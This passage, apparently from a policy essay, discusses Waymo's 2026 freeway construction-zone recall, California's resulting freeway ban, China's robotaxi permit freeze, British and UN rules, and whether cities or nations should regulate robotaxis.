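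Waymo described the remedy in an amended report of 2 July (NHTSA). The new software recognized freeway work zones better, ranked them more appropriately against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and public rides about a month later (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Waymo said it was returning to its whole freeway area, "including areas with construction" (Gizmodo).

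### What a recall proves

Congress designed recalls for cars that customers own. The manufacturer must tell owners about a defect and repair it for free, and the usual worry is that many owners never bring the car in. Waymo owned all 3,871 vehicles in its recall and updated them in two weeks, so the recall was a complete success as measured by the share of cars repaired.

But a recall's completion rate shows only how many cars received the remedy, not whether it works. NHTSA doesn't have to approve a remedy before a company uses it. Its 17 June letter to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), acknowledged the recall and asked the company to check that the details matched its records. The agency can investigate later if the problem returns, as it did with the school buses.

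California had decided before that a recall was not enough. In October 2021, a car run by Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, hit a road divider and a sign in the state. A small rounding discrepancy had shut down its driving system about 2.5 seconds earlier. NHTSA accepted that correcting the code was enough to fix the three affected cars. The DMV had already taken away Pony.ai's permit, and when it granted one again in late 2022, it required a safety driver.

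Waymo's repair may still have helped, despite the new freeway incursions. The recall report lists 13 incursions in just over five weeks of spring, while the DMV cited three in the fourteen weeks after public rides resumed. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, however, because the incursions came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on one day near Burlingame. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so it may be fairer to count days on which the software failed. There were three such days before the recall and one after it, which is far too few to measure an improvement. If the first car to enter a closed lane sent an alert, the operator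 could prevent some repeat incursions by rerouting any cars that were not already too close.

The incident on Interstate 280 exposed a gap in the recall's scope. The new software improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described this improvement as applying when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and police can slow traffic anywhere on a freeway.

### How much evidence should Waymo need?

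During the recall, Waymo decided when its cars were ready to return, but the order requires it to convince the DMV first. This is better after a repair has failed once, because a regulator that has to prove the cars are still unsafe may have to wait for another incursion.

The DMV wrote the order with an earlier restriction in mind. Its spokesman told KQED that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after those in May, but Waymo had told Quartz in June that it limited its freeway driving voluntarily. It is unclear from these accounts who imposed the limit, which ended without preventing the next incursion.

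Convincing the department could take a lot of driving. If Waymo's cars passed 1,000 freeway closures without entering one, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet that passed 200 closures a day would enter one about four times a week. To show that the fleet would enter no more than one a month, Waymo would need about 18,000 passes without a failure, which would take three months at 200 a day. It can collect some of this evidence without endangering road crews, because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Simulation and closed tracks can supply more if they include the odd arrangements of cones that confused the cars.

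The DMV has not given a timetable or published the number of tests it wants to see. If it published a target, its eventual decision would be easier to trust, and Waymo's competitors would know what they will face. The order still appeared to be in force in early December 2026.

After a second failure, the order banning driverless Waymos from freeways seems justified, though there is a fair case that it is too broad. None of the incursions on US 101 caused an injury or a collision, and freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than the city streets the cars now use instead. The department could have banned the cars only at night, when crews do much of their work, or only near planned closures. But a night-time ban would not cover daytime crews or police who slow traffic without notice, and a ban near planned closures would rely on the system that had just failed. Road workers stand a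 few feet from fast traffic and have no say in which cars pass them. The order also leaves the rest of the service running. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

### China's freeze on permits

China responded to the Wuhan stoppage by halting new robotaxi permits nationwide in April 2026. The halt was quick and didn't require the authorities to know why Apollo Go's cars had stopped. If other fleets depended on their servers in the same way, it also kept that risk from growing. But it penalized companies that had done nothing wrong, and it left existing cars on the road outside Wuhan. California, by contrast, took one company's existing cars off one type of road and left its competitors alone.

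The freeze began to lift in July. Momenta, a Chinese driving-software company, announced on 21 July that it had a permit to test robotaxis in Shenzhen, which had recently revised its rules and divided its roads into tiers (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) describes a gradual restart. In August, China introduced mandatory safety standards for level 3 and level 4 systems, according to *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit* (Global Times, 2026).

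In October the carmaker Xpeng received a license to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou as a "demonstration", the last major test before full commercial approval (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026). By 1 December Pony.ai had permits to test in Changsha as well (Monika, *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*, 2026).

China resumed issuing permits within about four months, while new standards were still being prepared, but it did not publish what had gone wrong in Wuhan. Other operators can follow the standards once they are issued, but they can't check whether their own cars have the fault that stopped Apollo Go's.

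### The British law and the UN regulation

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a goal that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher bar than the average driver. American law leaves that goal open. In Britain, a company must answer for how each authorized vehicle drives, and trips with no responsible person on board will also need a licensed operator. Penalties range from a notice to correct a problem to fines and loss of the authorization. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime, so a company that did in Britain what California accused Cruise of doing could face prosecution as well as a suspension.

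The act also gives cities a power that San Francisco lacks. The government can grant a passenger permit to a service that resembles a taxi only if the local taxi-licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, consents. The government plans to bring the full act into force in the second half of 2027, so Britain has little experience yet of how cities will use this power or how often companies will challenge their decisions.

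The UN regulation on automated driving deals mainly with trade. A manufacturer would have to show that it manages safety properly, present a safety case, pass tests, and then monitor its vehicles and report problems. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026, for a vote by the UN's vehicle-regulation forum in June. The draft has one version for countries that accept each other's vehicle approvals, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union, and a parallel version for countries outside that system, including the United States and China. A shared test could spare companies from proving the same thing in each country, but every country would still have to decide where robotaxis may operate and how many its streets can hold.

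### Should the nation or the city decide?

The best argument for national rules is that local vetoes could lead to deaths. If robotaxis have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, every month of delay in a large city allows injuries that they could have prevented. Drivers stuck behind a stalled Waymo turn up at council meetings, but the people a robotaxi would have spared don't, because nobody can identify them. A city may therefore give too much weight to blocked streets.

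Uniform rules suit robotaxis, as they do delivery robots, because many trips cross from one city into another. Few city governments employ anyone who can assess a safety case, and the ability of Waymo's software to recognize cones doesn't change when a car crosses a city boundary.

There is also a strong case for local control, because the problems are concentrated in a few places. Companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas since 2021, according to the Assembly committee, and fewer than 100 in any other state. Most of the country has never had a robotaxi block a street, so a national majority could easily approve rules that work badly in San Francisco. Local officials also find out first when something goes wrong. In Texas, where state law keeps cities from regulating driverless cars, the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to pause service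 while students travelled to and from school, and Waymo refused. The state has since adopted its own rules (ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

The freeway case supports state regulation more than city regulation. NHTSA had a recall report describing the defect, but California's DMV took the cars off the freeways, six days after the incursion on US 101. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Until then, the same software had been in use on freeways in those three states without restriction, which weakens a possible objection from supporters of national rules that California had in effect decided for the other states.

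A car's ability to recognize a closed lane doesn't depend on the city, so a single demanding national test would be enough to check it. How many empty cars a downtown can hold, and where they should go in a blackout, depend on its streets. Cities should have more say over those matters, though not necessarily a veto, which some cities would use to protect taxi drivers from competition. California could let a city submit evidence and request a limit on the fleet in certain areas or at certain hours, and require the DMV to answer within ten days. The DMV already has the power to impose such limits.

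If Congress takes up the SELF DRIVE Act again and removes the states' power to regulate driving performance before NHTSA has written a standard for construction zones, a company could challenge an order like the one of 11 November. There would be no federal rule to take the order's place.
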